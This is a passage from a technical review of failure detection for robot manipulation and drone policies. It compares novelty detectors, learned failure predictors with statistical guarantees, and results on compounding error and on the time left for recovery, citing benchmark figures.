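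OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of the 100 episodes with normal images and in 17 with the black rectangle. Mahato and Ren recorded no failures with the color shift, which suggests that the change was harmless, but this is weak evidence that the policy ignores color. The tasks and starting states were the same as in the normal episodes, 43 of which failed, and there is no obvious reason why false colors should prevent every failure. Fei and colleagues also found that new lighting, which included colored light, nearly always made OpenVLA fail.

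Mahato and Ren also looked for warning signs inside the policy. At each step they recorded the activations in layer 8, 10 or 16 of 32. They then trained a probe, a logistic classifier, to recognize the last steps before a failure. Automatic rules set the time of failure at the first wrong grasp, drop or stall, or at the time limit if none of these occurred. Unlike a novelty score, the probe learned from labeled failures.

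Within failed episodes under the black rectangle, the layer-16 probe separated the final 15 steps before failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. The probes at layers 8 and 10 scored 0.952 and 0.801. A baseline that measured how much the planned actions varied under small disturbances of the image scored 0.496, about chance. When Mahato and Ren applied the layer-16 probe without retraining to failed episodes with camera jitter, its AUROC fell to 0.689. The probe had therefore learned more than what a black rectangle looks like, but they note that it may have been responding to general image quality or to how far the task had progressed. A probe that only told late steps from early ones would also score well on this test.

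The same probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode with normal images, partly because Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from normal episodes. About one step in 20 exceeds that threshold, or 15 steps in an episode of 300, and a warning required two such steps in a row. Some of the warnings may have been right, because OpenVLA often failed with normal images. Still, an operator would have had to deal with several alarms per attempt, even though the probe's AUROC was nearly perfect.

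Mahato and Ren caution that their AUROC shows only that the activations before a failure are separable in hindsight, because they fitted and tested the probe on the same tasks, starting states and random seed. It doesn't measure whether the probe can predict failures in new episodes. They also trained the probe with a window of 20 steps before failure but tested it with 15, and nobody checked the automatic failure times by hand. AUROC is undefined for the color shift because all 100 of those episodes succeeded. Counting the warnings during them would have measured false alarms under a harmless change, but Mahato and Ren report warnings only for normal and occluded images.

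### What novelty detectors do under the same changes

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) made that missing measurement in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. They ran two novelty detectors on LIBERO-Plus with SmolVLA, a 550-million-parameter VLA that succeeded in 79 percent of rollouts with no changes applied. The first detector, logpZO, uses a flow model to turn each embedding back into noise and gives a high score when the result is unusually far from the center of the noise distribution. The second, RND-OE, trains one network to copy another's outputs on familiar embeddings and gives a high score when the copy is poor.

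Both detectors used the policy's own embedding. Their alarm threshold came from 20 successful rollouts per task with no visual changes, and about 90 percent of these stayed below it. The table gives false alarms as a percentage of successful rollouts.

| Change | SmolVLA's success rate | False alarms, logpZO | False alarms, RND-OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object layout | 64 | 50 | 57 |
| Lighting | 60 | 73 | 71 |
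| Background | 55 | 67 | 67 |
| Arm's starting position | 39 | 51 | 54 |
| Image noise | 37 | 69 | 67 |
| Camera position | 34 | 68 | 78 |

More harmful changes did not always cause higher false-alarm rates. New lighting lowered the success rate by 19 points and a new starting position lowered it by 40, but successful rollouts set off alarms more often under the new lighting. Both detectors caught at least 98 percent of the failures under every change, which is less impressive given that they also flagged most of the successes.

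When a visual change does less harm to the task, a larger share of alarms are false, because there are more successful rollouts to interrupt. Out of 100 rollouts with new lighting, about 60 would succeed, and logpZO would flag 44 of these along with all 40 failures, so about half of its alarms would be false. With a moved camera, it would flag about 23 of 34 successes and 65 of 66 failures, so about a quarter of its alarms would be false. These figures are rough because they combine averages over different tasks.

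Römer, Seeliger and colleagues found a similar problem on a real robot arm, whose tasks included stacking bowls and putting a toy brick in a drawer. They placed unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background. The policy succeeded in 85 of 152 rollouts, but logpZO raised false alarms in about 51 percent of the successful rollouts and RND-OE in about 60 percent.

Better recognition of changes still leaves many alarms on successful rollouts. Zhu and colleagues trained a detector on labeled examples of normal and changed scenes. It flagged 84.6 percent of 1,400 changed scenes and only 6.2 percent of normal ones, but OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of the changed scenes. Even if the detector caught all 649 failures, at least 535 of its roughly 1,184 alarms came before a success. An operator who stopped the robot at each alarm would have lost at least 71 percent of the successful rollouts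 in changed scenes.

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) moved the objects in LIBERO scenes and measured how far π0.5's embeddings lay from those of normal successful rollouts. This distance separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.78 on one group of tasks but 0.37 on another, where successful rollouts tended to look less familiar than failed ones.

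### Are these alarms really false?

All of these counts treat a rollout as a success if it completes the task, however clumsily, but Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the clumsy successes in their tests should perhaps count as failures. They changed the starting conditions of two tasks on a real two-armed robot. The robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and to wipe up a spill with a green towel instead of a white or gray one. With thresholds from normal conditions, most of their detectors flagged too many successful rollouts, but the robot was often slow or jerky in these rollouts.

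If the user cares about quality, a visual change that makes most successes slow or jerky would justify an alarm. Under Farid and colleagues' cost-based definition, such a success could have a cost of 0.3 instead of 0. *EqC* (2026) instead counts every completed task as a success, so that a detector gets no credit for interrupting a policy that has adapted to an unfamiliar scene.

The argument is stronger for changes that make the task harder. A crumpled towel is harder to fold, so worse movement is to be expected, but a dimmer lamp or a pan in the background does not make the task harder. A novelty score based on images also does not measure jerkiness. The green towel is visible before the robot moves, so an alarm at that point could only be a forecast of poor movement. To test such a forecast, researchers would have to compare the speed and smoothness of successful rollouts that a detector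 flagged with those of successful rollouts it did not flag. The success rates in LIBERO-Plus are not enough for this test, because they show only whether the robot completed the task.

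## Can a policy fail on observations like those it was trained on?

Yes, a policy can fail often on familiar observations. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark with 44 tasks, the strongest of four policies failed in 46 percent of rollouts under conditions like those in its training data. A novelty trigger is likely to miss these failures, but a failure predictor can still catch them because it learns which familiar scenes tend to lead to failure.

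### What goes wrong in a familiar scene

Sometimes the observation leaves out the fact that decides the outcome. Suppose a drone's depth camera shows an obstacle, and the policy plans a curved path around it. The drone crashes if the obstacle hides a second one behind it, and otherwise flies on safely. The first image is the same in both cases, so no score based only on that image can distinguish the crash from the safe flight.

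A policy can also fail on familiar observations because they don't show what happened earlier. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies on tasks such as lifting a bowl three times. The bowl on the table looks the same after the first lift as after the third, so a policy that sees only the current image cannot tell whether to lift it again. The best policy, π0.5, lifted the bowl the right number of times in two of five attempts and succeeded in one of five at a similar task with a button.

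A generative policy can also fail by chance, because the same observation can lead to a good plan or a bad one depending on the starting noise. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) left the weights of trained policies unchanged and replaced the random starting noise with one fixed noise vector, chosen in trial runs. This raised the success rate on 46 of 51 tasks, by up to 79 percentage points in simulation. *Boltz-Flow* (2026) instead makes the starting noise depend on the observation. With π0.5's weights frozen, this raised the average success rate from 94.65 to 98.10 percent, eliminating almost two-thirds of the failures. A novelty score based on the observation alone does not depend on the noise, so it cannot detect a bad draw.

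It is less clear how many failures come from a single bad draw. Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) found in *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* that averaging a policy's sampled actions left its performance largely unchanged. If isolated bad draws caused most failures, averaging should have prevented many of them, unless it also caused new ones. The results could be reconciled if a well-chosen noise vector steers the policy toward a better strategy throughout the rollout, while averaging only reproduces its usual one.

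Even a policy with the right strategy may lack precision on contact, as when the square nut slips or lands tilted on the peg. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, π0.5 folded a towel in all five attempts and put bread on a plate in four, but stacked one block on another in only two. Unlike a soft towel or bread, a rigid block can slip or shift if the gripper closes at a slightly wrong angle. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that in a simulated task, a can slipped out of the gripper on the way to its target, mainly because the gripper had not closed on the can's center.

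Policies sometimes make large errors even on their training data, where nothing is unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues compared the actions trained policies chose on training observations with the demonstrated actions. Errors more than three times the typical size were more common than a normal distribution would predict, both for generative policies and for policies that output a single best guess. Some of these errors may reflect an odd movement by the operator rather than a mistake by the policy.

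Demonstrations can also conflict. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute, 2025) reports that some recordings began with the arm standing still, because the operator made an error or the control interface was slow to load. Nearly the same image was so paired with waiting in some recordings and moving in others, and policies trained on them had trouble starting. The team removed the idle frames from the final stage of training for its simulated tasks, but not from the first stage.

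On one of those tasks, turning a cup upside down, the robot stayed in its starting pose throughout 89 of 200 rollouts under normal conditions. It never froze this way when the lighting, textures and camera settings were changed. A trigger that flags unfamiliar observations would therefore have missed the freezing and fired only under the changed conditions, where the robot did move.

Also removing the idle frames from the first stage made the robot start promptly, but it then performed the wrong task more often. Several tasks began with similar scenes, and only the written instruction distinguished them.

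When some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy can average the two routes and hit the obstacle. This is the best-known example of conflicting demonstrations, but Zhou and colleagues question how often it happens. They trained a policy that outputs a single action chunk, using an objective that gives less weight to large errors. On nine robomimic tasks it succeeded in 95.3 percent of rollouts, compared with 93.8 percent for a diffusion policy and 81.7 percent for ordinary averaging. Uneven errors in the data may therefore do more harm on these tasks than a choice between distinct strategies.

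Finally, a finite dataset covers some situations thinly, and a policy can fail in them. Barreiros and colleagues drew the starting positions for their normal simulated tests from the same distribution as the training positions. Policies trained on a single task succeeded in 19.5 and 13.5 percent of rollouts on two tasks with 49 demonstrations each, 50 percent on a task with 196, and 68.5 percent on one with 490, although the tasks may also have differed in difficulty. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a policy often froze when a cube started in a position that the training data covered poorly.

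Among failures on observations like the training data, novelty detection is most likely to catch those caused by having few demonstrations of a position, because a rare position usually lies farther from the nearest demonstration than a common one. *Human-Robot Copilot* calls such positions out-of-distribution, though they come from the same distribution as the demonstrations. Whether a detector flags them depends on the threshold its designer sets.

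### Predicting crashes without any novelty

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained and tested failure predictors on environments drawn from the same distribution. A novelty detector fitted to the training environments would find no shift in the test environments, so it would not help predict failures. The method treats the policy as a black box, so the policy may have been trained in other environments. Some test scenes could therefore have differed from the policy's training data even though they resembled the predictor's.

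The drone policy used a depth image to choose a prerecorded maneuver, much as in the group's 2021 study. In the standard setting, obstacles stood in random places and the drone flew mostly straight. In the occluded setting, Farid and colleagues added more obstacles, all hidden from view by the first ones, and gave the drone curved maneuvers that could hit them. The policy crashed in 25.3 percent of standard environments and 51.4 percent of occluded ones.

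The predictor had more information than the policy, which chose its maneuver from the image at the starting point. The predictor received 20 new images per second and evaluated the four latest together, so it could respond when a hidden obstacle came into view. The drone needs about half a second to stop, so a useful warning has to come at least ten images before the crash. Alarms during successful flights and crashes without a prior alarm both counted as errors.

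As in the group's 2021 detector, the guarantee is a PAC-Bayes bound, but it now limits the predictor's errors instead of the policy's cost. P₀ and P are now distributions over predictors, before and after training on N environments. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error satisfies

error ≤ training error + √R, where R = [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)] / (2N).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) replaces the Rényi divergence used in the earlier bound. For the drone, N was 10,000 environments, and another 10,000 were used to choose P₀. With δ = 0.01, the margin √R is therefore at least 0.02.

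Farid and colleagues also tested a robot arm that had to pick up one of three mugs, using a camera on its wrist. The arm approached in five steps and closed the gripper on the last. An attempt failed if the arm did not lift the mug or pressed on it with more than 20 newtons of force before grasping it. The researchers took three policies from different points in training, with different failure rates. The table gives all rates as fractions of simulated rollouts.

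| Setting | Policy's failure rate | Predictor's error | Upper bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | 0.253 | 0.101 | 0.128 |
| Drone, occluded | 0.514 | 0.125 | 0.154 |
| Mugs, best policy | 0.124 | 0.058 | 0.087 |
| Mugs, middle policy | 0.223 | 0.101 | 0.130 |
| Mugs, weakest policy | 0.485 | 0.118 | 0.142 |

The predictor was wrong in 12.5 percent of flights in the occluded setting, where always raising an alarm would have been wrong in 48.6 percent. In the standard setting, it was wrong in 10.1 percent, while never raising an alarm would have been wrong in 25.3 percent.

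The predictor also worked on a real drone, with 15 flights per setting. After each alarm, Farid and colleagues flew the same scene again without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. The predictor caught both crashes in the standard setting, with one false alarm, and all nine in the occluded setting, with two false alarms. Eleven crashes are too few to show that misses are rare, because a predictor that missed 24 percent of crashes would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all eleven.

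On the real arm, each policy made 30 attempts. With the best policy, the predictor predicted all four failures and raised two false alarms. With the middle policy, it predicted six of seven failures and raised three false alarms. That is an error rate of 0.133, slightly above the bound of 0.130. The bound assumes that test environments come from the training distribution, but real camera images differ somewhat from simulated ones. In one attempt, the predictor raised its alarm at the last step, just before a gripper finger hit the rim of the mug.

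### A predictor that never warns

A predictor with a low error rate can still miss many failures. The best mug policy failed in 12.4 percent of simulated attempts, and its predictor was wrong in 5.8 percent. If all of those errors were misses, the predictor would have missed almost half of the failures.

Farid and colleagues give a one-step example in which the outcome depends on x = o + ε. The predictor receives o but not ε, which stands for everything hidden from the robot's sensors. Both are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the policy fails if x is at least c. A predictor with the lowest possible error warns whenever failure is more likely than success, which here means when o is at least c.

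If c = 1, the policy succeeds in 87.5 percent of rollouts. The observation with the highest failure rate, o = 1, leads to failure only half the time, and after every other observation success is more likely than failure. The predictor therefore never warns of failure. More training data would not change this, because no predictor could be more accurate. The table follows from their formulas.

| c | Rollouts that fail (%) | Predictor's error (%) | Failures missed (%) | Successes flagged (%) |
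|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 22 | 44 | 13 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 18 | 64 | 7 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 100 | 0 |

As failures become rarer, the predictor looks more accurate and misses more of them.

To repair this, Farid and colleagues replace the plain error with a weighted one:

weighted error = (1 − λ) × (share of failures missed) + λ × (share of successes flagged).

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on how common failures are. With λ = 1/2, the weighted error equals 1 minus balanced accuracy. In the example with c = 1, the best predictor for that weight warns when o is at least 0.25. It misses 6 percent of failures but flags 29 percent of successes, and its plain error rises from 12.5 to 27 percent.

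Bounding the weighted error is harder, because nobody knows the true failure rate. Farid and colleagues use the training rollouts to compute a cautious lower limit on the frequency of each outcome. If p is the lower of the two limits, then with high probability

weighted error ≤ weighted training error + (5/3)√[(1 − p) ln(2/δ) / (Np)] + C√R.

The factor C grows as either outcome becomes rarer. Setting λ to 0 gives a bound on the share of missed failures alone, and setting it to 1 gives a bound on the share of flagged successes. In the drone simulations, both bounds were close to the shares measured in 20,000 new environments.

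The bound depends on Np, roughly the number of examples of the rarer outcome. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 environments, the middle term is about 0.07 if a quarter of the rollouts fail. If only one in 1,000 fails, that term alone exceeds 1, so the bound is useless. Reducing the term to 0.07 again would require about 3.3 million environments. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like other statistical approaches, works poorly for policies that succeed 99.9 percent of the time.

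Conformal prediction needs less data than the PAC-Bayes bound, but its guarantee holds only on average over possible training sets. In the one-step example with an error limit of 5 percent, conformal predictors met the limit on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it. The PAC-Bayes bound holds for all but a fraction δ of possible training sets, which matters because an engineer has only one.

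### How large the blind spot is

Failure rates under familiar conditions vary widely. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 33 failures in 2,000 rollouts on LIBERO. The older OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 clean episodes on five long LIBERO tasks. The table gives the failure rate of the best policy in each test.

| Source | Test under familiar conditions | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *NF-VLA* | 40 simulated LIBERO tasks | 1.65 |
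| *Beyond Data Scaling* | Short tasks with one real arm | 7.5 |
| Barreiros and colleagues | Turning a mug upright, real robot | 12 |
| Barreiros and colleagues | Moving a kiwi to the center of a table, real robot | 18 |
| Huang and colleagues | Ten tasks with a low-cost real arm | 46 |
| *X2Real* | 44 simulated tasks | 46.1 |

Failure rates are higher on harder tasks. In *LM-X* (2026), a policy failed in 20 percent of real-world attempts at inserting a part and aligning two small screw tips to within millimeters. In *HandsOn* (2026), a simulation benchmark for dexterous manipulation, the best of eight policies trained on many tasks failed in 71 percent of rollouts.

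These figures depend heavily on how researchers design the test. Barreiros and colleagues aimed for success rates of around 50 percent by making their tasks difficult, because that makes policies easier to compare. The time limit also matters. On the real robot, an operator let each rollout continue until the robot succeeded, became dangerous or got stuck. With the fixed time limit used in simulation, the failure rate for the mug would have been 50 percent instead of 12 percent.

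The share of failures that begin in familiar scenes also depends on how often the robot meets unfamiliar ones. In *X2Real*, the strongest policy's failure rate rose to 65.7 percent under unfamiliar conditions. If one rollout in ten were unfamiliar, 86 percent of failures would still begin in familiar scenes. The share is smaller for a policy that rarely fails under normal conditions. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT failed in 2.9 percent of normal LIBERO rollouts and 40.3 percent of those with a moved camera. If someone moved the camera in one rollout in ten, 39 percent of the policy's failures would occur with the camera in its usual place.

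This limits what a novelty check at the start of a rollout can achieve. Suppose the check flags every unfamiliar scene and 5 percent of familiar ones, regardless of whether the rollout succeeds. If one rollout in ten is unfamiliar and the failure rates match those in *X2Real*, the check would catch only 18 percent of failures. A check that continues during the rollout could catch more, because small errors can lead to unfamiliar observations, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

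## Does an unfamiliar observation come before the policy's mistake or after it?

An unfamiliar observation can come before or after the policy's mistake. If the scene is strange from the start, it comes first and a mistake may follow. If the policy makes a mistake in a familiar scene, the unfamiliar observation is a result of that mistake, so a novelty alarm comes late. A late alarm may still be useful if the error grows slowly and the robot can recover.

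### How one error leads to more

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a cloned policy's total error can grow with the square of the task's length, because mistakes compound once the robot leaves the demonstrated path.

Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step while it is on the demonstrated path. After the first wrong action it never returns to the path, and every step from then on is bad. The probability that the first t steps are all correct is (1 − ε)^t, so step t is bad with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which is about εt when εt is small. Adding this up over a task of T steps gives

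expected bad steps ≈ ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2.

For 100 steps and ε = 0.001, the approximation gives 5.05 expected bad steps and the exact sum gives 4.9. If the policy corrected every error immediately, the expected number would be εT, or 0.1.

| Steps in the task | Bad steps if every error is repaired at once | Bad steps if the policy never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
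| 500 | 0.5 | 106.8 |

The 100-step rollouts average 4.9 bad steps, but about 90 percent of them have none and the rest average 51.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Here J is the expected total cost of a rollout, with each step costing between 0 and 1, π is the learned policy and π* is the demonstrator. The expected number of first errors is at most Tε, and each can spoil at most T steps. In the example, the bound is 10, about twice the actual figure, because it treats every error as spoiling the whole rollout, even if the error happens halfway through.

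The bound is much lower if recovery is possible. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

If the demonstrator could always undo an error within ten bad steps, the extra cost in the example would be at most 1. But ε now means the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches, which may be far higher than the rate in the demonstrated states. To lower this rate, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation). The policy runs, an expert supplies the correct action for each state it reached, and the policy trains again on all the data collected.

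### Two timelines

If the observation at step t is familiar but the policy's action is wrong, the error cannot affect any observation before step t + 1. A novelty score based only on observations is therefore at least one step late. The delay can be longer if the monitor computes a score only when the policy plans a new action chunk. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that some leading policies execute actions for 0.5 to 1 second before using a new observation.

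The delay is often much longer than one chunk, because a wrong action may have no visible effect at first. The table shows two made-up rollouts of the nut task, in which the policy makes a new plan every eight steps.

| Step | Usual scene | Knocked camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The scene looks familiar. | The scene looks unfamiliar. **Novelty alarm.** |
| 96 | The gripper closes off-center on the nut. **Mistake.** | The gripper closes beside the nut. **Mistake.** |
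| 104 | The nut is slightly tilted, as in some demonstrations. | The gripper rises empty. |
| 140 | The nut slips. | The empty gripper is above the peg. |
| 144 | The nut lies where no demonstration left it. **Novelty alarm.** | The empty gripper opens. |

In the usual scene, the alarm comes 48 steps after the policy's mistake. When the camera has been knocked to a new angle, the alarm comes 96 steps before the mistake, but it would have come even if the policy had coped with the new angle. If the camera cannot show a disturbance, such as wind, the alarm again comes after the mistake.

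In one real-robot trial, the novelty score peaked when the robot was already failing. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle et al., 2025), a robot arm had to scoop rice from one bowl into another for 45 seconds. The novelty score was the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average training embedding, adjusted for how much the embeddings normally vary in each direction. With a policy trained on 20 demonstrations, the distance peaked at about 160 after roughly 25 seconds. By then the spoon was outside the target bowl, and the robot stayed stuck for the rest of the trial. Moletta and colleagues conclude that the distance is better at identifying states such as being stuck than at predicting final performance. The score also rose near the end of trials with two better policies, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and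 shook the camera.

An alarm that comes after the policy's first error can still come before the failure. Römer and colleagues treat several unfamiliar observations in a row as a sign of imminent failure, because further errors are then likely to compound until the policy cannot recover. Assessing the planned actions, as Liu and colleagues do, also avoids the delay and can in principle give warning of a wrong action in a familiar scene.

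### When errors grow and when they fade

Newer theory shows that errors need not compound quadratically. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study policies trained to give the demonstrated actions the highest possible probability. They assume that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state and that the set Π of policies the learner can choose from includes the demonstrator's. With n demonstrations and probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

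8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward. If the only reward is 1 for success, R is 1 and the length of the task does not appear in the bound. If each good step earns a reward, R equals T and the loss grows linearly. Both statements require the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as most robot policies do. Otherwise |Π| grows with the length of the task, and quadratic growth can return.

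The proof uses the fact that the learned policy and the demonstrator visit the same states until their actions first differ, so the probability that they differ somewhere in a rollout is the same whichever of them is in control. The result is consistent with the table of bad steps, which holds ε fixed as the task gets longer. But longer demonstrations also contain more information, so ε can fall. If it halves when the task grows from 100 to 200 steps, the expected number of bad steps is 9.7 instead of 18.8. Foster and colleagues found no growth with task length in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. If the demonstrator's actions vary at random, however, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow quadratically.

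The result is also hard to apply to robot arms, because it requires the policy to match the demonstrator's actions exactly most of the time. A policy can do this when it chooses among a few buttons, but not when it chooses a velocity. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with task length. This can happen even if the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and the physical system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die out exponentially. In the paper's construction, the demonstrations fit two different systems, and the corrections that stabilize one destabilize the other. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the demonstrator.

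The proof covers smooth policies that choose one action at a time and add at most a fixed amount of noise. It does not always apply to diffusion policies or to policies that output chunks of actions. In a simulation of the difficult system, a diffusion policy drifted less than plain behavior cloning, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error.

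*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long action chunks prevent exponential growth in error when the system is stable without the policy's feedback. The paper argues that many robot arms meet this condition because the policy outputs a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the gripper there. For other systems, it proposes adding noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the data include corrections of small deviations.

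How errors grow determines how much warning a novelty alarm can give. Suppose the gripper is 0.5 mm off course, the alarm fires at 10 mm and the grasp fails at 12 mm. If the deviation grows by 10 percent per step, the alarm fires 32 steps after the error and only two steps before the grasp fails. If the deviation shrinks by 10 percent per step, the alarm isn't needed and never fires.

Compounding error is also often given as a reason to execute long action chunks, since a policy that plans less often has fewer chances to react badly to its own drift. Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation with diffusion policies that received only the two latest observations. Each policy planned 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them before planning again. On four simulated tasks, policies trained on human demonstrations did best with chunks of intermediate length. Policies trained on a scripted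 demonstrator, which used no older information than the policy could see, did best when they executed a single action.

Zeng and colleagues then added pauses and other memory-dependent behavior to the script for one task, attaching a table leg, and intermediate chunks became best again. Reducing compounding error had less effect. Increasing the demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the preference toward shorter chunks only slightly, and three rounds of human corrections also made little difference. With only 100 scripted demonstrations, however, executing four actions was best, which supports the older explanation for small datasets. The evidence against compounding error as the main cause comes from this single task.

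Some of these failures might not trigger a novelty alarm. The robot repeatedly aligned the table leg but never inserted it, because two observations did not show how long it had been trying. Each movement resembled a demonstrated one, so only a monitor that tracked time or progress would probably detect the problem.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the delay between a policy's first wrong action and the first novelty alarm. Xu and colleagues, Römer and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues report detection times, but they measure them from the start of the rollout rather than from the first wrong action.

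Measuring the delay requires a definition of the first error. *ProTracer* (2026), a system that diagnoses failures from recordings, defines the onset of failure as the earliest deviation from which the robot never recovers, so a missed grasp followed by a successful retry does not count. This onset can be identified only in hindsight, and it can come well after the first wrong action. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for VLAs, instead had people watch videos of failed rollouts and mark the moment of failure or, where that was unclear, when they would have taken over. One version of the detector could raise its alarm before the marked time, but it had learned from failed rollouts and did not measure novelty.

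*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this directly. It used a language model, GPT-5.2, to mark the onset of failure in simulated LIBERO rollouts. On average, the onset came 40 percent of the way through failed OpenVLA rollouts and 48 percent of the way through failed π0 rollouts. The paper's detector had also learned from failures. For both policies, its score rose most sharply at a point within 2 percent of the rollout's length from the average onset. The score peaked later, 11 percent of the rollout's length after the average onset for OpenVLA and 7 percent after it for π0.

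Park and colleagues also tested novelty detectors on OpenVLA, and we can roughly estimate from their results when the alarms came. They report balanced accuracy and a time-weighted version equivalent to timestep-wise accuracy. The two differ by half the true positive rate times the average detection time. For a Mahalanobis-distance detector, the scores on familiar tasks were 0.670 and 0.604, so the average alarm came between 13 and 39 percent of the way through the failed rollouts it caught, depending on the true positive rate. For a nearest-neighbor detector, the range is 25 to 49 percent.

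The Mahalanobis alarms therefore came before the average onset of failure, but this does not show that novelty predicted the failures. The average could be 13 percent only if the detector also flagged about two-thirds of the successful rollouts, and 39 percent only if it missed about two-thirds of the failures. Some early alarms may have been false alarms in rollouts that later failed for another reason.

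### How much warning is enough

An alarm is early enough if it leaves enough time to respond before recovery becomes impossible. For an automatic stop, the response time is the computing delay plus the time the robot needs to come to rest, which was about half a second for the drone. If a person has to take over while the robot keeps moving, the response time also includes the time that person needs to notice the alarm, understand the scene and take the controls.

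In the made-up batch of nut rollouts, the forecaster raised an alarm 50 steps before the nut slipped, or 2.5 seconds at 20 steps per second. If the operator needs two seconds to take over and the arm needs half a second to stop, there is no time to spare. Freezing the arm at the alarm would give the operator more time, as long as the nut does not slip while the arm is still.

The point after which recovery is impossible is harder to find, but researchers can estimate it in a simulator. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of each rollout every eight or ten steps. They restarted failed rollouts from the saved states, at least four times each, with small random changes to the arm's movements. They call a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from there is at least 50 percent. They also compared a fixed recovery script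 with letting the policy continue. In the script, the arm freezes, releases any object it was gripping and backs away, and then the policy tries again.

| Policy and tasks | Failed rollouts | Had a recoverable state if the policy continued | Had a recoverable state with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with moderate action noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
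| OpenVLA-OFT with strong action noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In 52 of the 66 failures in the first row, the policy's estimated chance of success was below 50% at every saved state, including the first. No alarm during those rollouts could have helped if the only response was to let the policy continue. In the other 14, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 44 out of 220. In rollouts where the relevant events occurred, this was a median of seven steps after the robot first tried to grasp the object and 34 steps before it dropped it, so a monitor that waited for the drop would have been too late. With the script, the median moved to step 64, so a better response can allow a later alarm. For π0.5, however, the script made the median earlier, moving it from step 90 to step 70.

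The alarms usually came too late for the policy to recover by itself. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested four kinds of monitor, none of them a pure novelty score. Each fired after the last recoverable state in more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible. One monitor, which counted the time since the gripper last moved by more than a centimeter, caught 88 percent of the failures in the first row, but at step 133 on average. For comparison, an alarm at a random time would also have been late in about 73 percent of recoverable failures with OpenVLA-OFT, because the last recoverable state often comes early.

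The deadline depends partly on the time limit, not only on the robot's state, because a restarted rollout had only the steps that remained of the original 220. When an additional test gave π0.5 a fresh allowance of time, the last recoverable state moved later by a median of 30 steps. Recovery can also become easier again as a rollout continues. In 8 of 20 failures that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined more closely, the script's chance of success did not simply decline over time. A human operator might also recover from states where both the policy and the script fail, but the experiments did not include one.

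## Can a monitor trained only on successful runs detect failures?

A monitor trained only on successful runs can detect many failures, usually as they happen, by treating any departure from those runs as a failure. How well this works depends on which departures its score measures and whether the robot still operates under the conditions of those runs.

### Why researchers leave failures out

Good policies rarely fail, so failures take a long time to collect. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a two-armed robot successfully folded a towel in 48 of 50 attempts under normal conditions. At that rate, recording 100 failures would take about 2,500 attempts. Some failures damage the robot or the objects it handles, and somebody also has to label the recordings. Even a large collection may not include the kind of failure that happens next. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognize a slipping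 nut may not recognize a nut that lands tilted on the peg.

Successful runs take little extra work to collect, because the policy's training demonstrations are successes and ordinary testing produces more. A monitor can learn what those runs look like and flag whatever differs. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, call this one-class approach the standard framing. It assumes that, in whatever the monitor measures, new successes will resemble earlier ones and failures will not.

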